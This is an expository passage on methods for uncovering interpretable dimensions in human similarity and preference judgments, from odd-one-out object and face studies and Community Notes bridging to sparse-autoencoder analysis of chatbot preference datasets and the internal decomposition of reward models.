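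It also averages over a particular population. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports recruiting its raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The objects represent the vocabulary of American English. Different items can produce different dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied a similar approach to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

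### Thirty-five dimensions or sixty-six

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the same choices with a different procedure in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. For each pair of objects, they counted the triplets that contained both and how often the rater kept the two together. They turned these counts into a table of similarities, with a small correction for sparse data. For example, a pair kept together in 5 of 8 triplets gets a similarity of (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The procedure then looks for a list of non-negative numbers for each object, so that the dot products between lists reproduce the table.

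Mahner and colleagues chose the number of dimensions by hiding some entries of the table and finding how many dimensions gave the best predictions of them. The visible entries of such a table can determine the hidden ones, and the test then stops penalising surplus dimensions. The researchers therefore limited how much of the table the model could see during the test.

Their procedure produced 35 dimensions, which predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE's 66 dimensions. Both methods also predicted similarity ratings for a separate set of 48 objects about equally well, with a correlation of 0.90, though the SPoSE result is for its original version.

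Predictive accuracy on this task therefore gives little reason to prefer one number over the other. Mahner and colleagues warn that when their method has more dimensions than it needs, the extra ones can model noise and still look coherent to people. So a dimension with a sensible name may still reflect noise.

Some of SPoSE's finer dimensions seem to carry real information. Hebart and colleagues compared the 66-dimension map with the 49-dimension one on eight sets of similarity ratings within categories such as animals and vehicles, and the larger map did better on seven. To find dimensions that did not depend on the random starting point, they also fitted the model 72 times and kept the version whose dimensions recurred most reliably. Far fewer dimensions matter for any one object. According to *VICE* (2022), which introduces a later method, 6 to 11 dimensions per object account for most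 of SPoSE's predictive performance.

### How Community Notes decides what to publish

X shows a note under a post only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a rule called bridging. The system infers the camps of raters from their ratings, using the formula given earlier (quality plus the product of the two leanings).

An example with two raters shows how the formula produces bridging. Their leanings are +1 and −1, and the example leaves out the terms for general generosity. If the first rates a note 1 (helpful) and the second rates it 0 (not helpful), a quality of 0.5 and a note leaning of 0.5 explain both ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If both rate the note 1, its quality is 1 and its leaning is 0. X bases publication on the quality number, so high ratings from one side alone are not enough for publication. The live system adds conditions, including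 a minimum of net helpful ratings and a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note's leaning.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreas Andreou and Michael Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two axes instead of one, using 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes. X does not release its own figures for each note, so they checked their procedure against X's decisions to publish or reject notes. In an earlier one-axis fit, a randomly chosen published note had a higher quality number than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time.

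A two-axis solution can be rotated freely, so they rotated it until the first axis lay along the direction in which notes differ most. Across 400 redrawn samples of notes, that direction typically moved by only about a seventh of a degree. To name the direction, they used the text of the notes, which the model had not been given.

### Left, right and a second disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes into ten topics and looked at where each topic fell. On the first axis, notes about immigration, elections and climate are on average furthest from zero, while notes about scams and cryptocurrency are closest. They interpret this axis as left versus right. It doesn't perfectly match the usual political line-up, since the average note about guns falls on the opposite side from the average note about immigration. But they cite a 2026 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that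 supports their interpretation. It compared X's own single axis with external measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the axis lines up with left and right.

On the second axis, the war in Ukraine and COVID have the most extreme average positions, while immigration averages near zero. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news and official statistics. Two people can vote the same way and still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. But the keywords matched only 21% of notes and are more likely to match notes in English.

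A fitted model will divide the variation between two axes even when the ratings contain no pattern. In randomly shuffled ratings, the two axes still split the variation evenly. A better test is whether adding another axis improves predictions of unseen ratings. It did for the real ratings but not for the shuffled ones. The "all topics" column below shows the typical prediction error on a scale where 0 is "not helpful" and 1 is "helpful". This test used a smaller set of 55.7 million ratings from July 2026.

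| Axes in the model | All topics | COVID notes | Ukraine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| One | 0.309 | 0.335 | 0.352 |
| Two | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.282 |
| Three | 0.289 | not tested | not tested |

The other two columns come from a harder test, which checked whether the second axis reflected only what a note was about or how controversial it was. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated each rater's position from eight topics, leaving out COVID and Ukraine. They then froze those positions, fitted the COVID and Ukraine notes using half of their ratings, and predicted the other half. Raters' second coordinates reduced the error on these notes more than their first coordinates did. When they shuffled the second coordinates among raters, the improvement disappeared. Controversy alone can't explain this result, because the model has to predict which raters will like a note as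 well as how much they will disagree.

The test shows that raters differ in a second way that carries over between topics, but not that this difference is trust in institutions. The second axis from the eight-topic fit correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main fit (0.26 in absolute value), so it may not be the main fit's second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos also could not rule out that the second axis partly reflects how generous raters are, or how far they are from the political centre in either direction. Among active raters, these two factors together account for 9.6% of the variation on the second axis. Considered separately, X's groupings of raters by region, country or language account for 7.1%.

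The raters who shape the axes are also unrepresentative of the pool. The most active tenth of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings. Regularisation pulls raters' positions towards zero, but less strongly for those with at least 50 ratings. Among these raters, positions form two distinct clusters on the left-right axis and a continuous spread on the second axis.

### What happens to notes that divide people the other way

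The second axis is related to which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% that divided raters least along the left-right axis. They sorted these into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest zero and 11.7% in the furthest.

The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes far out on the second axis attract fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes those with few ratings. Without a minimum, the published share falls from 45.8% to 2.7%, which exaggerates the relative difference. The gap persisted at every minimum tested.

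The fitted quality of these notes falls from about 0.8 in the nearest group to below 0.6 in the furthest, whether the model has one axis or two, so X's single axis is probably not why they fail. The earlier example helps explain why a second axis makes little difference. If half the raters give a note 1 and half give it 0, its quality comes out near 0.5 whether or not the model has an axis to describe the split. Adding an axis without changing the publication rule would therefore not get these notes published, and some of them may simply be less helpful.

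The one-axis model loses the record of who supports notes that appeal to one end of the second axis, and treats them as mildly divisive notes of lower quality. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should use the missing information. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be looser.

Their result also weakens Goyal and colleagues' case for a single axis, which rests on votes in the US Congress. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) on roll-call votes, which record each legislator's position. When parties are strongly polarised, votes follow party lines, so one dimension fits well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. The number of dimensions a model recovers can therefore reflect the circumstances of the choice as much as the opinions behind it.

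### Faces and the people who compare them

A model that tracks individual raters can separate what people notice from how much each person cares about it. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected 638,180 odd-one-out choices about 4,921 face photographs. They recorded which of 1,645 raters made each choice, along with the rater's self-reported age, gender, nationality and ancestry. They asked raters to choose the person who looked least similar to the other two and to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background.

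SPoSE can only assign numbers to objects in its training data. Andrews and colleagues instead trained a neural network that turns a photograph into a list of 128 numbers, so it also works on faces that nobody has rated. The training again rewards correct predictions of choices and penalises both large and negative numbers. In the version without rater information, 22 dimensions remained in use. Eight of them had a correlation above 0.9 with another dimension, so there are fewer than 22 distinct properties.

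To name the dimensions the model had learned without labels, the researchers sorted the faces by their value on each dimension and asked people to describe the resulting grid of photographs. They grouped the 708 descriptions into 35 topics. Several dimensions matched demographic labels, such as "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian" and "elderly". Others matched features such as a wide face, balding or facial hair.

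In a further check, people placed 20 new faces along each grid without being told what its order meant. Andrews and colleagues used these placements to calculate how similar the faces should be, then compared the result with the model's similarities. The correlation was 0.83, so people could see the order in the pictures without being given a word for it.

The choice of photographs probably made demographic dimensions easier to find. Andrews and colleagues divided a larger collection into 56 groups by estimated ethnicity, gender and age, and sampled from each with equal probability, so raters saw many triplets in which people differed on these attributes. If the photographs had shown people of similar age and ancestry, the same raters might have relied more on hair or face shape.

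Two dimensions corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, although the instructions had told raters to ignore expression. Their use of expression resembles a rater quirk, because they would presumably not give a smile as a proper reason for their answer. The researchers could recognise it because their instructions had ruled out expression in advance. Without those instructions, a smiling dimension would have looked like an ordinary part of how people compare faces.

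### Weights for each rater

Other versions of the model give each rater a weight between 0 and 1 on every dimension. The model multiplies both faces' values by the rater's weight before taking the dot product. Suppose two faces each score 2 on an age dimension. That dimension adds 4 to their similarity for a rater with a weight of 1, but only 1 for a rater with a weight of 0.5.

These weights improve predictions. On new triplets of faces from the original set, the most popular answer accounted for 65.5% of choices, and a model that treats all raters alike can beat that figure only by chance. Models with rater weights matched or exceeded it. On triplets made up entirely of new faces, one of these models predicted 61.7% of choices. Its accuracy fell to 52.8% when Andrews and colleagues randomly reassigned the choices among raters, so that the model applied the wrong person's weights.

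The weights also contain information about the raters' backgrounds, which the model never received. Andrews and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell two groups of raters apart, such as Americans and Indians, from their weights alone. For nationality and two measures of ancestry, the classifiers ranked a random pair of raters from the two groups correctly about 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also did better than chance for the other attributes tested.

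Demographics therefore appear in this model through both the people photographed and the raters. A dimension such as "east asian" describes the person in the photograph, while the weights describe how the rater makes comparisons. Raters of any background can use the "east asian" dimension, and raters from different countries can weight it differently.

The classifiers do not show why the groups differ. Raters in different countries may, for example, be familiar with different faces or have understood the instructions differently. The test covered only the two largest groups for each attribute, and only raters who had made at least 200 choices. The results also don't show that a rater's weights reflect only nationality, since people from the same country can still compare faces differently.

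### Evidence for a name

In these three systems, past choices can be used to predict new ones, but accurate predictions do not show that a dimension has the right name. The name "made of metal" has strong support because people who never saw the odd-one-out task had listed that property for the same objects. Independent measures of ideology support the left-right axis. The main evidence for "trust in institutions" is the order of the topics, which the same researchers used to choose the name. A direct test would be to ask a sample of raters how much they trust health agencies, news organisations and official statistics, and then check whether their answers correlate more strongly with the second axis than with generosity or political extremity.

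In a reward model, similar dimensions could come from the base model instead of the raters. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models the names of 128 THINGS objects and asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a map from each model's answers and compared it with the human map. Models trained to follow instructions matched it more closely than models without that training, while model size made little difference. Earlier work they cite had already found that language models can organise concepts much as people do.

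## Taking a preference dataset apart with a sparse autoencoder

Preference data for chatbots are harder to analyze than odd-one-out choices, because two long responses can differ in dozens of ways. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reduces these differences to a short list of features and calculates which ones are associated with a response being chosen. The method works directly from the preference pairs, without a reward model, so a feature's weight must come from the raters' choices or the responses they had to choose between, not from a bias inherited from a base model.

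Movva and colleagues analysed seven public datasets. Community Alignment and PRISM contain choices by recruited raters who talked to chatbots about their values. Anthropic's HH-RLHF combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and the Reddit dataset treats the comment with more upvotes as the chosen response. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 training mixture. The researchers removed conversations that were not in English and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

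### From two responses to a few differences

The first step is to turn each response into an embedding, a vector chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one embedding from the other, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

Subtraction removes whatever the two responses share. The earlier three-number example split the vector (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) into a bulleted list of strength 2 and an apology of strength 1. If the other response has the same apology but no list, its vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is the list direction with strength 2 and no apology. Swapping the two responses changes the strength to −2, so the sign of a feature's strength shows which response has more of that feature.

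Each dataset gets its own SAE with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. SAEs for the internals of a language model often have tens of thousands of features, but Movva and colleagues found that two responses to the same prompt differ in a limited number of ways. The choice of 32 is a judgment call. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 features produced 72 distinct, readable features, compared with 24 from the 32-feature SAE. Across the seven datasets, however, larger SAEs didn't predict choices better.

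The researchers also tried replacing the SAE with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. On average, only 4.9 of its 32 directions received a name that passed their checks, compared with 19.6 for the SAE. They also repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point. Features from one run generally had a close counterpart in the other, but the researchers give examples rather than a rate of agreement and checked only this dataset.

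### Naming a feature and measuring its effect

In the second step, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses in each pair differ. Repeating this with different examples gives five candidate names for the feature. For each name, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better, or that neither does. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's activations. Movva and colleagues keep the name with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

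This check rules out names that have nothing to do with the feature, but it is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Mean fidelity across the datasets was 0.33. A perfect correlation isn't possible because the verdicts take only three values while the activations vary continuously. Even so, many names describe only part of what activates their feature. Movva and colleagues advise treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of activations before relying on it.

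The third step relates each feature to the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is the weight on the feature. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a difference in win rate. This is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more, with the difference in length held fixed. For refusals on LMArena, the difference is −31 percentage points. Because the researchers assign the labels A and B at random, this means a refusing response wins about 35% of the time and the other response about 65%.

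The regressions control only for length. On LMArena, for example, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type is associated with a 19-point advantage. If better chatbots also use more Markdown, formatting would get a positive weight even if voters were choosing the better content. Pukdee and colleagues described a more severe form of this problem, in which winners and losers come from different pools. Each feature also has its own regression, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same choices. Movva and colleagues therefore present the weights as correlations, and note that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects the raters' reasons.

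### How much the features capture

If the features describe what matters to raters, they should predict choices nearly as well as a reward model does. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives response A a better chance of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features scored 0.672, and a reward model built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.766.

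The results behind this average vary widely by dataset. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so they recovered only 30%. A list of features from HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from the same pairs.

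Most of the HH-RLHF gap arises before the SAE is applied. A model that used all 1,536 numbers in the embedding scored only 0.647, so the embedding lacks much of the relevant information. It probably doesn't capture whether a response is correct, so a rater who always chose the more accurate response might leave little trace in these features. The embeddings also cover only the responses, not the prompt. Adding the prompt made little difference on average, but when Movva and colleagues also let the prompt and response interact, the HH-RLHF score rose to 0.674.

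Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found a sharper trade-off between readability and predictive accuracy when they applied the same kind of SAE to choices made by language models. The SAE produced 18 readable features and predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.61. A neural network trained on the prompt and both responses scored 0.81, but at most six of the 32 features the researchers extracted from its internal numbers were readable. Much of an AI judge's choice seems to depend on combinations of differences, which a list of separate differences misses.

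Movva and colleagues also checked the features against raters' own explanations. They used Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), in which raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. They took 5,000 pairs with explanations and asked a language model whether each explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. The explanations did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

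The result shows that the features often describe things raters noticed. It is weaker evidence about what they wanted, because the researchers told the language model to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a response for discussing the environment would count as a match even for a feature that lowers the win rate. Inactive features are also an easy comparison, because they describe differences that barely exist between the two responses.

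Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices in five of the datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer.

### What a dataset is able to measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the responses in a pair, so that a choice could reveal an opinion about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the choices. If both responses about the yellowing houseplant name overwatering in every pair, the choices can't show whether raters care about naming the cause, no matter how many raters there are. The first two steps of the method find measurable preferences without using the choices, so a developer can run them before paying any raters.

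PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to talk to the chatbot about something that mattered to them or represented their values, but they generated the responses differently. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the chatbot engages with a contentious question. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write several responses that "represent diverse values", and its features mostly concern content, such as luxury, tradition, community or the environment.

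Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the responses lack variety. They used a language model to simulate a rater who always prefers the response with more traditional values, such as respect for religion and authority. They then trained a small Llama model on these choices and measured how often its new responses were more traditional than the ones it gave before training. The result was 49%, no better than chance, when the rater chose between several ordinary responses from one model. It was 56% with PRISM's responses from 21 models and 81% with responses written to represent diverse values. The simulated rater's preference was the same throughout, so the low figures were due to the responses it had to choose from.

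A missing feature is therefore not evidence that raters don't care about something. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four ordinary responses contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Yet people in all five countries they surveyed differed widely on both.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

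Two preferences recur in nearly every dataset. Raters choose responses that answer the question directly, and they choose structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some point in opposite directions:

| Dataset | Feature | Difference in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
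| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |

These features come from separate SAEs, so features with similar names may represent different things. To make the datasets comparable, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general descriptions and had a language model apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The reversals remained. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. An informal tone was preferred on LMArena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 descriptions.

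A preference that appears in one dataset and reverses in another is more likely to be tied to a situation than to be a general liking for the feature. The Reddit and PRISM results on humour don't show that Reddit users value it and PRISM raters don't, because the datasets differ in who chose, what they were asked to do, which prompts they saw and which responses were available. Someone can enjoy a joke under a Reddit post and reject the same joke in an answer about abortion.

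The reversals also matter for developers who combine datasets. A reward model's input doesn't identify the dataset, so opposite preferences become another form of hidden context. They can cancel out, or the larger dataset's preference can prevail. The same problem exists within HH-RLHF, where the 14-point penalty for going along with dangerous requests averages over judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

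### Refusals on LMArena

The penalty for refusing is the largest effect on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found chatbots correctly declining toxic requests while the rival response often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Responses without sexual content also had a 14-point disadvantage. That effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of being refused can't fully explain it.

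The feature named "refuses user's request" probably covers more than refusals. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The other pairs may include evasive or partial answers, which people could have good reason to reject.

Experiments suggest that part of the penalty for refusing is unrelated to wanting harmful content. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the chatbot made up. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that the way a chatbot responded or refused accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%. The LMArena figure combines a dislike of curt refusals with a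 wish for the forbidden content, and the two can't be separated using the votes alone.

On LMArena, the voter usually wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for an explicit story and votes for the chatbot that writes it would probably endorse "it did what I asked" as a reason. The feature would then track a value rather than a quirk, though a developer may not want a chatbot to act on that value.

Wedgwood and colleagues collected judgments from three language models on response pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. For a feature that described fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing them, the difference in win rate was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the human raters.

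Movva and colleagues then ran a causal test on the training labels. They took the LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the result. Without any swaps, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, so it was systematically favouring the unsafe responses. With 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

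This shows that the feature picks out pairs that strongly influence what a reward model learns about safety. It doesn't show how much of the original problem those pairs caused, because swapping a label both removes a vote against refusing and adds one in favour. Deleting the same pairs would have measured the effect of removing those votes separately. The swaps also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots, moving 16 of 30 by at least 50 points on its Elo rating scale.

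### The penalty for sustainability

On Community Alignment, a response that emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options has a 34-point disadvantage, winning only about a third of the time against a response that doesn't. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the raters don't care about the environment, or suspect a demographic effect in which a mostly conservative group of raters had passed on its politics.

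Movva and colleagues reject both readings. They point out that 75% of the raters identify as centre or left-leaning, so indifference to the environment is unlikely to be the main explanation. The 75% probably leaves out raters who gave no political position. In Zhang and colleagues' data for Brazil, France, India and Italy, 72% to 83% of the raters who gave a position placed themselves at the centre or on the left, but only 42% to 52% of all raters did, because many gave none. The penalty also comes from English conversations only, and the raters who wrote those may have a different political mix.

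The pairs themselves are better evidence. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the planet. A beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Neither person had asked about the environment, and in both pairs the chosen response answered the question.

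Such answers are common because Zhang and colleagues told the model generating the responses to represent diverse values, whatever the question. One way to do that is to write an environmentalist's answer to a question about clothes. Sustainability would then be a sign that a response had drifted from the request.

Raters also penalised other themes that the model brought in unasked, as we would expect if that is right. Responses did better when they did not emphasise community (by 20 points), technology (19) or economics (14). Those that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details did 25 points worse. The strongest positive feature in the dataset, at 36 points, describes responses that give practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Raters seem to have valued getting an answer to their question, and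 the sustainability feature captured that value indirectly.

At least one rater did endorse sustainability where it was relevant. Explaining a choice about a restaurant in Barcelona, this person praised the response for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

The evidence that relevance explains the penalty is still incomplete. Movva and colleagues give three example pairs. In one, about why remote work is growing, the rejected response mentioned lower emissions from commuting, which is arguably on topic. A direct test would compare the penalty on prompts about the environment with the penalty on other prompts. If relevance is the explanation, the penalty should shrink or reverse on the environmental prompts. The SAE can't separate relevant mentions from irrelevant ones by itself because it receives only the responses.

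The weight on sustainability also varies significantly with raters' political orientation and country, although Movva and colleagues don't report which groups penalise it more. They estimate an average weight of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across raters. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 90% of raters penalise sustainability. Group membership may change the size of the penalty, but a minority of raters could not have produced it alone.

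A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions. The model also receives the prompt, so in principle it could learn when sustainability is relevant, but only if the data contain enough pairs where it was relevant and the rater chose the answer that mentioned it. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test whether it occurs.

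### Paragraphs, lists and differences between raters

Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so the researchers could also estimate a separate weight for each rater. They assumed that the weights for each feature follow a bell curve and estimated the curve's average and spread. A wide spread means that raters differ on that feature.

By this measure, the use of paragraphs instead of lists is the most divisive feature. It has a 48-point disadvantage overall, the largest in the dataset. Its weight averages −0.37 across raters, but the standard deviation is 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn the majority's preference for lists and apply it to everyone.

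Some raters give reasons for preferring lists that fit the definition of a value. One said they chose a cycling itinerary because the list made the route easier to read and understand. A few such comments can't show how many raters had a reason and how many chose lists out of habit.

The weight on paragraphs differs significantly by the rater's age, gender and education. The weight on a related feature, drafting text as prose without an outline or template, differs by country. Formatting may partly stand in for the rater's group, but the results include only the statistical significance of the differences, not their size. Raters also wrote many of their own prompts, so if older and younger people asked for different kinds of text, their weights could differ even if they would agree about any particular pair.

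Knowing a rater's taste in formatting only slightly improves predictions of their choices. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each rater's conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs for that person, then predicted their choices in the rest, which improved AUC by at most 1.1%. They see being able to choose what to personalise as an advantage, because a developer could adapt a chatbot's layout to each user without also adapting its politics.

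### Principles written by a language model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that reverses Anthropic's Constitutional AI. It starts from the choices and asks a language model to find written principles that would explain them.

A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, and the rules with the most correct answers minus wrong answers become the "constitution". Findeis and colleagues test the constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

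Ordinary preferences make this a weak test, because a language model can often guess what people chose without any rules. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when it picked the better response without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed one derived from 65 other pairs. The rules therefore contained information that the model would not have supplied itself.

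Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten SAE features and the top ten rules for each of five datasets. With length and the other items on the same list controlled for, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules. The SAE had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both methods had eight significant items. When the researchers combined the two lists for that dataset, eight of the rules remained significant but only four of the features did.

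The methods also find different things. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad rules, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity. It missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena and the sustainability penalty on Community Alignment. One likely reason is that a language model asked to justify a choice will propose respectable reasons, whereas the SAE identifies differences between responses before the choices are considered.

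The methods' results agree where they overlap. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that favours neutrality over providing information. Where the rule applied, it matched 58% of choices on PRISM but only 41% on LMArena. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM raters like a neutral tone and LMArena voters dislike evasion.

Findeis and colleagues also used their method to explain a difference between demographic groups. Raters born in one region had ranked the chatbot Mistral-7b unusually highly in PRISM, and the constitution for these choices suggested that they liked its concise answers. Raters from a second region had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, and the rules for their choices often favored more detailed answers. Findeis and colleagues generated the first constitution from 30 pairs and the second from 80, and held none back for testing. They acknowledge that different constitutions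 can fit the same choices equally well, and that someone who wanted to confirm a stereotype could pick one that did.

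## Looking inside reward models: sparse features, probes and causal tests

The features that Movva and colleagues found in preference data describe what a reward model could learn from its training pairs. To find out what a model has learned, researchers examine its internal numbers and, in the more informative experiments, change them to see what happens to the score.

### Splitting a score into parts

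Nadaf argues that reward models are in some ways easier to study than chatbots. At each step a chatbot scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, whereas a reward model produces a single number, w · h + b, where h is the model's final vector. Any method that splits h into parts therefore splits the reward too.

One method splits h by layer. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total, and h is the total after the last layer. A layer makes two additions. Its attention component brings in information from other positions in the text, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) component then processes each position separately. This gives

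reward = w · (starting vector) + w · (first addition) + w · (second addition) + … + b

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so there are 64 additions, each worth a definite number of points.

Another method splits h by SAE feature:

reward = sum of (strength × points per unit) + w · error + constant

As before, a feature's points per unit are its direction multiplied by w. The error is the part of h that the SAE doesn't reproduce. The constant cancels in comparisons.

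Suppose an SAE finds three features in two answers about the yellowing houseplant. One answer is a bulleted list that names overwatering as the cause, and the other is an encouraging paragraph that names no cause.

| Feature | Points per unit | Strength in the list | Strength in the paragraph | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a cause | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bulleted list | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
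| Encouragement | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The list's features add up to 3 points and the paragraph's to −1.5, a gap of 4.5. If the model's actual scores are 5 points apart, the remaining half point comes from the error.

Even a small SAE error can have a large effect on the reward, because ordinary SAE training minimises error across the whole vector without taking the reward into account. Suppose h has a length of 50, w has a length of 0.2, and the SAE captures 99% of h's squared length. The error then has a length of 5. If it points along w, it changes the reward by 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 73%. *IR³* (2026) describes an SAE with an extra penalty on errors along w, to bias the dictionary towards features that affect the reward.

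A feature changes the score by a fixed amount per unit of activation only when the SAE reads the final vector. If the SAE reads an earlier layer, later layers still process its features, so their effect on the score can vary from one response to another.

### Contributions and causes

Nadaf compared the layer-by-layer contributions with a causal test on two reward models built on Llama. Skywork-Reward gives a response a single score, while ArmoRM rates it on 19 qualities and combines the ratings in proportions that depend on the prompt. He first calculated contributions for 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness). In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every category.

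The causal test is called activation patching. The researcher runs the reward model on the chosen response but replaces one component's output with what that component produced for the rejected response. The later layers run as usual, and the change in the score measures how much the score depended on that component. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour for a single pair, and Nadaf patched one pair per category.

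The two methods identified different parts of the model as important. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention components about a third to halfway through the model. The rank correlation between contributions and causal effects averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. These averages are rough because each covers only three pairs, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

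A component's contribution leaves out its indirect effects. Suppose an early component detects that a response names a cause. Its contribution is only 0.1 points, but a later component uses its output and adds 3, so removing the early component would lower the score by 3.1. Near the end of the model, a contribution can also overstate the effect of removing a component. If a late component adds 2 points, and another would add the same 2 points in its absence, removing the first doesn't change the score. Nadaf attributes the weak effects of the late MLPs to this kind of redundancy.

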